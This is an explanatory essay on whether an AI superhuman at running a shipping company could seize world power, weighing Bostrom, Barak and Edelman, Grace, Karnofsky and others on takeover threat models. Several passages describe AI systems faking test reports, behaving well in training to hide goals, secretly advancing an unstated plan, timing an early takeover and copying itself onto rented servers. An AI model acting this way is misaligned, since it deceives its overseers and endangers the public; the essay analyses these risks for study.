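# Would an AI that is superhuman at running a company also be able to seize world power?

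## What the question asks

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence expect AI systems to manage companies one day, and some of them expect AI systems to become able to take control of the world from humans. They disagree about whether an AI with the first ability would also have the second. Suppose the board of a container-shipping line gives the chief executive's job to an AI, and over ten years the AI earns higher returns than any human executive has earned with comparable ships, crews and debts. The question is whether governments should fear this AI because of its business record alone, leaving aside any other grounds for fear, such as a talent for breaking into computer networks.

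An AI is *superhuman at running a company* if it reliably achieves better business results than the best human executives would with the same capital, staff and legal position. The shipping AI meets that standard.

The dispute goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could gain control of the planet. He listed strategy and economic productivity among the "superpowers" that would help it do so. The computer scientist Ernest Davis soon objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, doubted that superior intelligence gives much advantage in long-range strategy. Katja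 Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) named money, allies and social standing as advantages that intelligence might not overcome. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought it might well be true that AI will eventually outdo humans at most or all cognitive tasks, but rejected the stronger thesis that a single AI will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over the world. The shipping AI raises the same issue for a single occupation, running a company.

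Whether an AI could seize power is a separate question from whether it would want to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that loss of control requires both a system that can undermine human control and a tendency in that system to use its abilities that way. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, illustrates this with an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count blades of grass. An AI might also seek power because a person instructed it to. This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that the shipping AI seeks power, and considers only what it could do.

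### What a company takes for granted

The chief executive of a shipping company decides which ships to buy, which routes to drop and how much to borrow. They also hire and dismiss senior staff, bargain with banks, ports and unions, and draw up a plan for the coming years, which they change when a rival cuts its prices. Very little of this is physical work, and the plan fails unless several thousand other people carry it out.

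People carry out a shipping company's decisions largely because of arrangements the company did not make. If a customer refuses to pay a freight bill, the company can sue, and the court can seize the customer's goods. Ownership of the ships is registered, and police and navies enforce it. Crews report for duty because they want the wages and the work is lawful. A rival line may undercut the company or poach its captains, but it does not sink the company's ships, because the state would imprison the directors who ordered it. If everything goes wrong, the company goes bankrupt. Creditors take the assets, shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested, the managers look for other jobs, and somebody else buys the ships.

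A *bounded domain* is an activity with a measurable goal, stable rules, outside enforcement and recoverable losses. Business fits this description fairly well, but governments confiscate companies, gangs extort them, and some executives win by bribing officials or rewriting the rules in their own favour. The goal is also less measurable than a profit figure suggests, because it may take a decade to learn whether ordering twenty new ships was a good decision. A plan's *horizon* is how long it must work before anyone can judge its success. Bostrom's critics differ on this point. Barak and Edelman group company leadership with long-range strategy and doubt that an AI would have much of an edge at either.

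### What counts as world power

*World power* means control over the main decisions of most of humanity that no coalition of others can reverse. These include who makes the laws, who goes to war, and who receives food, energy and medicine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could end human civilisation or human control over it, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. By that standard, depending on machines or temporarily delegating to them is not enough. If losing a shipping line's AI would stop a port from loading ships for a month, the port would depend heavily on that AI but could still replace it.

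*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that protect human power, measures a person's power by their capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Wealth gives its owner that capability only as long as other people accept the money and the law protects the account. Members of the 2014 reading group debated what would happen if an AI traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. One member thought the fortune would give the AI's masters dangerous leverage, including the means to pay for research into more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets for good before it let a single actor become that dominant. Both accepted that the AI could trade that well, but they disagreed about how everyone else would respond once they noticed.

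Influence over one state is also less than world power, even if it extends to governing that state. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, and the British Parliament ended its rule in 1858. The ability to destroy is also different from the ability to rule. A government with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people in countries it cannot command. An AI also depends on people to run its power stations and build its chips. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability of AI systems to keep their hardware, power and supplies going without human labour. An AI that destroyed its human suppliers before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running.

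In a *takeover*, an AI or a group of AIs gains world power against the will of most people. Official documents mostly use a wider term, loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies the term to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed published definitions and found that they vary too much to yield a common one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards qualifies. If the board of the shipping line could not switch off its AI chief executive, it would have lost control of the AI, but little would change outside the company. Regulators can therefore have good reason to worry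 about an AI manager without believing that it could take over anything beyond the company it runs.

Humans might also lose their influence without a takeover, through many ordinary decisions to rely on AI. This is called *gradual disempowerment*. Bales (2024), as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguishes three outcomes: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement could happen this way, without a coup, if company boards and ministries delegated one decision after another to AI.

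### The argument, premise by premise

The case against fearing the shipping AI runs through several essays, and none of them sets it out in full. Reconstructed from them, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Business is a bounded domain. Profit measures success, rules change slowly, courts and police enforce them, and a company that fails leaves most people unharmed.
2. A takeover is not a bounded domain. No running score shows whether the plan is working, opponents change the rules once they notice it, nobody enforces the bargains that the AI strikes with its allies, and a failed attempt may end with its operators deleting it.
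3. An AI's success in business depends on those bounds.
4. Therefore success in business is weak evidence of an ability to take over the world.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can mean two things. It may be a claim about learning, that the AI became good at business because markets gave it clear feedback on thousands of its decisions, and that attempts at conquest provide no such feedback. Or it may be a claim about execution, that the AI's decisions take effect because courts, banks and crews act on them, and that they would stop doing so in a takeover. Someone could accept the claim about execution but reject the one about learning. If the AI learned to negotiate, plan and read people from sources far broader than commerce, it would keep those skills outside the bounds, even though people would no longer carry out its orders.

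A little arithmetic shows what "weak evidence" amounts to. How far a good business record should raise anyone's estimate depends on a ratio:

P(superhuman business record | able to take over) ÷ P(superhuman business record | unable to take over)

Suppose an observer initially gives the shipping AI a one in a hundred chance of being able to take over the world, and any AI with that ability would almost certainly excel at running a shipping line. If half of the AIs without that ability would also excel at it, the ratio is 2, and the ten-year record raises the estimate only to about two in a hundred. If only one in fifty of them would, the ratio is 50, and the estimate rises to about one in three. These numbers are invented. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI capable of taking over the world could manage a fleet, but people disagree about how many AIs could manage a fleet superbly without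 being able to take over the world. On the same assumptions, failure would be far more informative than success, because an AI that tried its best and still ruined the company almost certainly could not take over the world.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the AI's business record is weak evidence that it could seize power, not that it lacks the ability. The record should not alarm governments much, but they would still have to test the AI for other dangerous skills.

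### Skill, resources and permissions

When people ask whether business success would "carry over" to a takeover, they may mean any of three things. One is whether the AI's skill would carry over. *Transfer* means that an ability an AI has learned or demonstrated on some tasks extends to different ones. The shipping AI knows how to bargain with a port authority that wants its business. Whether it could bargain as well with a general who suspects it of treason is a question about transfer, which experiments can partly answer.

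The AI directs the company's ships, payroll and perhaps many computers, but it does not own them, and some would be much more useful in a conflict than others. Banks can freeze the company's accounts within hours, but ships and computers keep working for whoever physically holds them, as long as someone supplies fuel, electricity and spare parts.

The answer also depends on *affordances*, which are the things others allow an agent to do, such as holding property, signing contracts or commanding staff. Grace notes that if AI systems get their power from dealing with society, that power will depend on the affordances people choose to grant. The shipping AI commands thousands of employees because the board has told them to obey it, and the board can withdraw that instruction. But an AI that had used ten years of signing authority to buy power stations, or to make several governments dependent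 on its fleet, might keep much of its position after the board withdrew its authority. An AI whose skill transferred perfectly could therefore still fail because it lacked permissions, and an AI with mediocre skill outside commerce could be dangerous because of what its employers had already let it acquire.

### Ability against defenders who also have AI

The definition of superhuman management compares an AI with human executives, not with executives who use comparable AI themselves. An AI attempting a takeover would face opponents who also have such AI. Even if an AI in 2030 could outwit every intelligence service of 2020, its success would depend on the intelligence services of 2030 and the AI systems they use. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives no fixed list of abilities that would be enough to undermine human control. Experts do not know which combinations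 would be enough, if any, and the answer varies with the setting and the safeguards.

By Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower in a field only if its capabilities there substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that beat every chief executive one at a time might therefore still fall far short of a superpower in economic productivity. Whether any AI could get that far ahead is disputed. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental modules with no single place to improve them, and he saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else.

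How far an AI can surpass humans at a task depends partly on *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly. If business has a lot of headroom and political strategy has little, an AI could be far better at business than any human executive but barely better at political strategy than an experienced statesman. The reverse is also possible. Even a small lead can be enough in a contest, because the slightly better side may win most of the time.

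### Three views

Some writers argue that an AI could outperform every human chief executive and still be unable to take over the world, because running a business is a limited task that law, markets and willing staff support. Their opponents reply that a takeover would consist mostly of planning, persuasion and managing large organisations, so the same abilities would serve for both. A third group argues that both sides look for the danger in the wrong place, because companies run by AI could end up in control through ordinary commerce, without anyone seizing power.

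## The case that business skill would not be enough

The writers who doubt that business skill would lead to world power still expect AI to become very capable. Barak and Edelman think that within a few decades it will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. Grace ends her list of counterarguments by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she sees no argument that makes it overwhelmingly likely. These writers doubt that doing many tasks better than people would be enough to give AI power over them.

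### Work that others can judge early

Barak and Edelman sort jobs by how soon anyone can tell whether the work is good. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, even though the bridge must stand for decades, because engineers can test the design for cost and strength before building starts. Picking shares to earn the most by next week is also short-term. A strategy for raising a company's market value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. They say the leaders of companies and countries pursue long-term goals, as would any AI that plans to take over the world.

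They therefore disagree with sceptics who call business a bounded domain. An AI that outperformed every human shipping executive for ten years would be evidence against their own view, since they expected human leaders to keep up with AI at this kind of work.

Barak and Edelman compare two firms in a thought experiment. In one, a human chief executive uses AI engineers and AI advisers. In the other, AI does everything. An adviser at the first firm might recommend carrying freight below cost on one route to win market share. The chief executive can understand the reason, watch the market share and drop the policy if it fails. An AI chief executive would have an edge over a human one with AI advisers only if it found strategies that no adviser could explain. Barak and Edelman liken such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice. The program has an answer to every reply its opponent could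 make, and to the replies after that, so the only full explanation may be a tree of moves too large for a person to read. A board that adopted such a business strategy would have to follow it for years without being able to check it, and would lose the benefit if it stopped halfway.

They doubt that such strategies would work, mainly because the world is too unpredictable for long chains of move and counter-move. They also doubt that a careful board would trust such a strategy, since people cannot agree even on how well human chief executives have performed. An AI might have better intuition than any human executive, but they found no evidence of that in the AI of 2022. They also see little evidence that leadership ability carries over between settings as reliably as chess talent does. Their example is Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded after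 leaving Apple.

The thought experiment leaves out a middle case. An AI chief executive could give the board a sensible reason for every decision, tied to a figure the board can track, and still choose between equally sensible options to advance a plan it never mentions. For example, two port terminals may be equally good investments, but one handles most of a country's grain. The board's checks would catch bad management but would not reveal why the AI chose the grain terminal.

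### Defenders with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that "in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful". They think the second is necessary because a hostile AI would face defenders with short-term AI tools for writing code, detecting misinformation and monitoring other AI systems. If those tools were about as good as anything the hostile AI could use, it would have no decisive advantage. Governments could also use them to produce formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, and so block many of the ways an AI might break into sensitive networks.

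Grace similarly argues that an AI making art by itself in late 2022 would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. She sees three advantages that the AI might keep over a person with equally good tools: some abilities may not exist as tools, an AI that knows the final goal can fit each part of the job to it, and people lose time switching between their own thoughts and a tool. She expects this delay to matter mostly in small, quick decisions. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone has time to fetch a calculator before a large financial decision. If she is right, human defenders would be at a greater disadvantage in a fast-moving crisis than in a contest that lasted for years.

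Chess is a less comforting precedent, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, a program trained by reinforcement learning, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman would reply that chess is far more predictable than politics or business. The safety they expect from human defenders therefore depends on their claim that extra intelligence adds little to long-range plans.

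### Whether training on short tasks produces long-term aims

Barak and Edelman also expect companies to build mostly short-term AI because it is easier to train. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and every step carries a probability *p* of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The chance of reaching the reward is then

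(1 − *p*)^*H*

If *p*, the chance of failing at each step, is 1 in 100, a figure chosen for illustration, the program completes a 100-step task about 37 times in 100, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. A shipping line that has ordered twenty ships cannot take back the order and try something else, as a chess program can by returning to an earlier position. The formula exaggerates how hard it is to learn business, because freight rates and quarterly accounts give some feedback along the way, but a secret plan to seize power would provide much less feedback.

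In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. AI companies now routinely use it to train their leading models, so the obstacle is smaller than it looked then, although no company can wait ten years for each reward. An AI may also learn about the long term without long-term rewards. *Mechanism 1*, a comment thread on the essay, points out that language models are trained to predict the next word, yet acquire a reasonable understanding of how events develop over long periods.

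An AI could understand the long term without having long-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI trained on short tasks has no reason to develop such goals, and they give the example of a language model predicting text. If the model wrote "blah" ten times in a row, the next "blah" would be almost certain, so a model trying to maximise its total score over a whole text might make a few bad predictions at the start to make later ones easier. Models do not do this, because training rewards each prediction separately, on text that people wrote.

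*Mechanism 1* describes how a long-term goal could arise anyway. A company wants an AI to write good software. Its engineers can judge the code by reading it, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running it is often the better test, but it rewards an AI that hides faults or fakes the reports. Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering, perhaps because customers have stopped returning, and trains the AI not to tamper. The AI may learn to stop, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would eventually discover. In the second case, it has a reason to care about events far in the future, even though the company only wanted help with short tasks.

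Selection could have the same effect without teaching any single AI a new goal. If 5 per cent of AI systems already had long-term goals and the other 95 per cent cheated whenever they could get away with it for an hour, a company that discarded the cheats would be left with the AIs that had long-term goals. The commenter guessed, "wildly" by their own account, that tampering had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

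Edelman, who answered on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, thought that businesses would notice. He compared employing such an AI to shoddy accounting, which puts the employer at risk and which companies spend money to avoid. A commenter in *Mechanism 1* replied that training away the visible failures would be cheap and would appear to solve the problem, and likened it to the overuse of antibiotics. Edelman accepted that an AI could plausibly behave well in training only to protect a hidden goal. But he argued that the second hypothesis requires this to happen all the time, because otherwise people would still have powerful AI without such goals.

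That is a good answer only if people can tell which of their AI systems are reliable. The issue here is the aims of the AI systems guarding against the shipping AI, not whether the shipping AI itself wants power. A navy with a hundred monitoring systems, ninety of them sound, could still be in trouble if the other ten watched its communications and nobody knew which ten they were. *Mechanism 1* raises a related worry, that many AI systems might separately undermine human checks to score well on their own tasks, which would make it harder to use one AI to check another.

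Edelman, again writing as benedelman, asked the critics why an AI without superhuman long-term planning should be more likely to take over than an ambitious person with equally good AI tools. Other people's alliances and threats of retaliation have so far stopped every would-be ruler of the world, and he thought they could stop an AI too, provided it was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. He thought this should lower some people's estimates of the risk, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

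### Knowledge, money and trust

Grace questions whether humans rule the planet because each of them is clever. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, who has average intelligence but lives in twenty-first-century America and can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from knowledge that other people gathered and passed on, and from banks and communications that let strangers work together. An AI as clever as one human, but without access to that knowledge or those systems, should do about as well as Alice.

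By the same reasoning, there are limits to what an AI slightly cleverer than any human could achieve with full access to society. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick. Grace concludes that a person twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. She allows for exceptions in fields that depend on a few outstanding people. For example, if the best mathematicians can all solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten has overtaken all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human.

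She also concedes a point that weakens the argument considerably. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, AI could be in a stronger position than a comparison of individual intellects suggests. Some knowledge is missing from the internet because people pick it up by copying colleagues or by using a factory that someone else designed, but she expects AI systems to acquire it too if people give them the same opportunities as humans.

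The Manhattan Project comparison holds for a single, modestly superhuman AI. But a company that can run one copy of an AI chief executive can run thousands if it can pay for the computers, and a hundred thousand copies working together would be closer to the Manhattan Project than to von Neumann. Grace treats the amount of AI thinking as an open empirical question. She writes that AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could. The shipping AI's place in this range depends on how much computing power it controls, which cannot be inferred from its profits.

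An AI that works for a company would also have difficulty acquiring money of its own. It usually receives no wages, because it doesn't need them to do the work, and the profits go to the owners. Grace infers that AI systems may contribute enormously to the economy without accumulating wealth. This seems right for an AI that writes advertisements, apart from any influence it can slip into the text. It applies less well to a chief executive, who spends other people's money. The shipping AI could not keep the line's profits, but it could decide which firms received contracts and which governments received loans, as long as the owners approved the accounts.

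Grace also calls AI systems intrinsically untrustworthy employees, because nobody understands them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a new situation. Even an AI with excellent values has this problem if it cannot prove that it has them. Employers would therefore often prefer a person with good tools, unless the AI was so much better that the gain outweighed the risk. The shipping line's board must already have decided that its AI was worth the risk. Ten good years would win the AI more trust in commercial matters, perhaps from customers and port authorities too, but would give a general much less reason to accept its orders.

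Her most general argument is that intelligence is one advantage among several. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. One objection is that humans are too alike in intelligence for comparisons among them to reveal much about a mind far outside the human range. She answers that people differ widely at some tasks, such as chess, where the best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst. That is comparable to some guesses at the gap between amateur play and random moves. Her evidence shows that intelligence alone rarely makes a person powerful, but it covers only people, who each have one body and one working day, whereas software can run as many copies at once.

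### Flaws that a good business record would not expose

Another sceptical argument is that an AI could excel at business and still have serious flaws elsewhere, since all complex programs have bugs and all people have blind spots. Developers find and remove the flaws that spoil an AI's work, but have little reason to look for others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, and this did not harm his chess. Similarly, the shipping AI might have badly mistaken ideas about how soldiers behave when two governments give them opposite orders, and its developers would not discover this from ten years of freight contracts. More intelligence might not correct the mistake either, because someone who is completely certain that the Earth is flat will use their intelligence to explain away photographs showing that it is round.

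The argument is strongest when two activities have little in common. Chess tests almost none of the beliefs that a politician needs, but running a multinational company tests many of them, including beliefs about what frightens people, whom they obey and when they lie. An AI that was often wrong about these would lose money. The main thing it would lack is experience with opponents who are willing to use violence, or who would rather suffer heavy losses than make a deal.

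Some sceptics add that specialists beat generalists. An Olympic triathlon champion would lose to a relay team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner, because training for one sport leaves less time and muscle for the others. If AI works the same way, the most capable systems will be teams of specialist programs. The program coordinating them would not need to be especially clever, and people could replace it if it misbehaved. A single AI that tried to be best at hacking, persuasion, engineering and strategy would then lose to the specialists in each field.

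Optimists about general AI reply that larger language models usually improve at most tasks together, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3. Sceptics answer that a child also improves at everything while growing up and still ends up specialising. But a chief executive does not need to be the company's best engineer or lawyer, only to find good ones and get them to work towards the same end. An AI seeking power could use specialist programs in the same way. The stronger part of the sceptics' argument is that a coordinator can be easy to replace, though this holds only while the people with the right to replace it can do so in practice.

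### Attempts that come too early

Sorting AI systems by whether they seek power and whether they could take it gives four cases:

| | Unable to take over | Able to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not seek power** | A useful but flawed tool, which may still cause accidents | A very powerful helper |
| **Seeks power** | A failed attempt, which warns everyone else | A takeover |

Sceptics who use this scheme expect nearly all AI systems to stay in the left-hand column for a long time. If some of those systems sought power, they would fail. After each failure, governments would study what had happened, watch for the same method and spend more on safety research, so the next AI would face a harder task. The outcome would then depend on whether defences improve faster than AI does.

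A clever AI might try to seize power before it was strong enough, because it may have rivals or its owners may be about to replace it. Suppose the shipping AI has a 10 per cent chance of success today and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year, but has only a 15 per cent chance of still being in place by then. Waiting gives it a 7.5 per cent chance of success (0.15 × 0.50), so it does better to act now. These numbers are invented, but an AI could face such a choice whenever its developer was preparing a better model with different goals. An AI that acted this early would probably fail, and the world would learn from the failure.

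Failed takeover attempts would protect people only if they came before a successful one and people responded properly. One objection is that an AI which expects to lose its chance within a year must expect somebody else to be in control by then. If whoever takes control is hostile and capable, a warning a few months earlier may not help much, and if they are friendly, people may not need it. Sceptics answer that even a short warning can change which kind of AI developers build next. But a commenter in *Mechanism 1* finds it plausible that even a failed takeover that killed people would lead only to a few days of headlines, some political squabbling and a repair of the specific fault, after which companies would carry on as before.

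### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, but people have become vastly more powerful by making tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

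Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows that an advantage in intelligence soon stops helping. But a person is still much better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can offer the dog something it likes more. The shipping AI might do the same with people. It would not have to persuade a port director to act against their own interests if it could pay them, promote them or tell them something damaging about a rival. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, an AI could still gain many allies by rewarding people who cooperate.

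### Which arguments would survive more capable AI

In some of these arguments, the AI would lack skill; in others, it would lack resources or permission to act. Some would hold up better than others if AI became far more capable than the best human executives.

| Argument | What the AI would lack | If AI became far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range plans gain little from intelligence | Skill | Holds if the world itself is unpredictable, and fails if human planners are the limit |
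| Flaws remain outside the trained domain | Skill | Weakens as training covers more kinds of task |
| Specialists beat generalists | Skill | Weakens if the AI can direct specialists |
| One clever mind is no match for a society | Resources | Fails if the AI can run and coordinate enough copies |
| Defenders have AI too | Resources | Holds if their AI keeps pace and stays reliable |
| Owners receive the profits | Resources and permission | Holds while owners can enforce their rights |
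| People distrust AI | Permission | Holds until the AI earns or fakes enough trust |
| Early failures alert everyone | Permission | Weakens if the AI can hide or has no need to hurry |

The arguments about distrust and ownership would hold even against a brilliant AI, as long as people kept refusing to give it authority. But refusing would become more expensive with each year that the shipping AI earned more than its human rivals, and a competing shipping line might give its own AI the authority that this board had withheld.

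## The case that the same abilities would serve for both

Those who think a business AI could also seize power argue that companies will train it in most of the skills it would need, because those skills are also worth money. A multinational company wants an AI that can plan years ahead, get people to do what it asks, manage a large organisation and protect computer networks. It may also want the AI to do research, and to design and operate equipment.

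### Where the tasks overlap

| What the shipping AI does | The nearest equivalent in a takeover | What the AI would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Plans which ships to buy over ten years | Plans the order in which to acquire money, computers and allies | A safe way to test the plan, and time to recover from a mistake |
| Bargains with banks, ports and unions | Recruits officials and army officers | Courts to enforce the bargain, and allies who can help without risking prison |
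| Manages thousands of staff | Directs human helpers and copies of itself | Lawful authority over the helpers |
| Protects the booking and payment systems | Breaks into other networks and stops its operators from shutting it down | Permission to practise on real targets |
| Improves engines and routing software | Develops weapons or more capable AI | Laboratories, materials and specialised equipment |
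| Raises loans and invests profits | Pays for computers and allies | Money that banks and governments cannot freeze |
| Schedules cranes, ships and repairs | Controls factories, drones and robots | Machines that keep running without human repair crews |

Running a company and seizing power sometimes require nearly the same skill. An AI that finds security flaws in a company's payment system for programmers to fix could find similar flaws in the systems of a bank or a navy. Bargaining skills overlap less, because a port director who dislikes the company's terms can simply turn them down, but an army officer asked to commit treason may report the AI.

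Almost everything in the last column is a resource or a permission. The overlap in abilities is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the AI's skills would fail outside commerce, but it barely weakens the claim that the AI needs courts, banks and crews to carry out its decisions.

A sceptic can accept every row and still object that the AI would have to be close to the best in the world at nearly all these tasks at once, which no human has ever been. Suppose each of the seven rows requires outperforming 99.9 per cent of workers. If the seven abilities were independent, only one person in 10^21 would meet all seven standards, so almost certainly none of the world's 8 billion people would. If the abilities always came together, one person in a thousand would, or about 8 million people. Human abilities lie between these extremes. People who score highly on intelligence tests tend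 to do better at most jobs, but nobody has time to master seven professions.

If larger models keep improving at most tasks at once, an AI would have less need to specialise in one profession, although researchers would have to measure how closely the abilities improve together. Some sceptics concede that a single general-purpose AI might surpass the best humans in all these fields, but doubt that it would also surpass the specialised AI systems that other people would own by then.

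### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom thought that one AI might get far ahead of all its rivals. He called the abilities that would matter most cognitive superpowers, and *Superintelligence 8* lists six of them:

- Intelligence amplification is skill at making AI more capable, including the AI itself.
- Strategising is skill at reaching distant goals against opposition.
- Social manipulation would win the AI support and help it escape human control.
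- Hacking would let it steal computers and money.
- Technology research would give it weapons and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity would pay for the rest.

Nick Bostrom did not expect an AI to begin with all six superpowers. In *Superintelligence* he allowed that an AI might answer intelligence-test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. But he thought one superpower could produce the others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research but very bad at conversation could design a version of itself with better social skills.

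In the takeover he described, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it eventually does more of that work than they do. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so its abilities grow very quickly and it gains whichever superpowers it lacked. It then behaves well while it prepares in secret, and carries out its plan openly once it is ready.

The shipping AI would have to start with money. One reader who discussed the chapter in *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with plenty of money and no more than human powers of persuasion could probably get AI researchers to help it, and could raise the money through business or hacking. Another reader worried more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate than about one that traded shares, because the shipping AI would know how to deal with the physical world.

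Making money looks like a slow way to gain the other superpowers, though. Beating every human shipping executive is not a superpower in Bostrom's sense, and an AI running a shipping company would have to compete for researchers and computers with technology companies that also want to build better AI. The company's directors would probably notice if it spent its profits on an AI laboratory. An AI that did AI research would need permission from fewer people, so governments should worry more about a superhuman record in AI research than in shipping.

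### Numbers without genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI would not need superpowers to defeat humanity. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, but no better. Developing such an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so its developer could use that same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines.

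Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should fear them, and should fear a similar population of AI systems for the same reason.

His conclusion depends on how many copies there would be, which a short calculation can estimate. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model has *N* parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developer trains it on *D* tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* arithmetical operations, and generating one new token takes about 2*N*. The computing used in training could therefore generate

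6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The size of the model cancels out, so if *D* is 20 trillion, the result is 60 trillion tokens. An AI generating ten tokens a second would produce 72 million tokens in a working year of 2,000 hours. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens would amount to about 830,000 work-years, which would take a staff of 100,000 a little over eight years.

Karnofsky's figure is far larger. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy continuously for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is about 1.4 billion working years of 2,000 hours each, roughly 1,700 times the 830,000.

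The whole difference comes from the amount of computing used for training. A computer doing 10^14 operations a second could run a model with 5 trillion parameters at ten tokens a second. By the rule of thumb, training that model on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^26 operations, about 1/1,700 of what Karnofsky assumed. He took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy. If developers reach human-level AI with much less training than he assumed, they may reach it sooner, but the computers they used to train it will run far fewer copies.

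If the training took four months, the same machines could do 830,000 work-years of labour in the next four months, as much as about 2.5 million people working full time. But this is only about one worker for every 2,000 people of working age, and Karnofsky's argument requires an AI population in the same range as the human one. The estimate is also generous in some respects, since it ignores the computation needed to read documents. It would fall by nine-tenths if the AI needed ten times as many tokens to do a person's work. On these assumptions, the copies would have to multiply a great deal before their numbers alone threatened everyone.

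The shipping line would probably rent most of those computers, and the supplier could cut it off. Karnofsky expects the threat of shutdown to hinder AI systems without stopping them. Copies that appeared to be working for a company might spend its computing time on their own plans. Human allies might rent servers in their own names, so that the authorities saw only ordinary customers. He does not think strict limits on the number of AI systems would remove the danger either. As long as there are computers for hire everywhere, one AI that broke into a few of them could copy itself, earn money and rent more.

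### What copies could do that employees cannot

Karnofsky's argument would work even if the copies were no better organised than people. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that they would be much better organised. He says he is only 25 per cent sure that his account is roughly right.

A company that hires a brilliant engineer gets one person's working hours. If the engineer were an AI, the company could make a million copies, each with the original's judgement and unwritten know-how. It could also copy a whole team whose members already worked well together. Because thousands of copies would share the cost of training, the company could afford to train the AI in every field it needed. This partly answers the objection about specialists, since an AI would not have to choose between seven professions as a person does.

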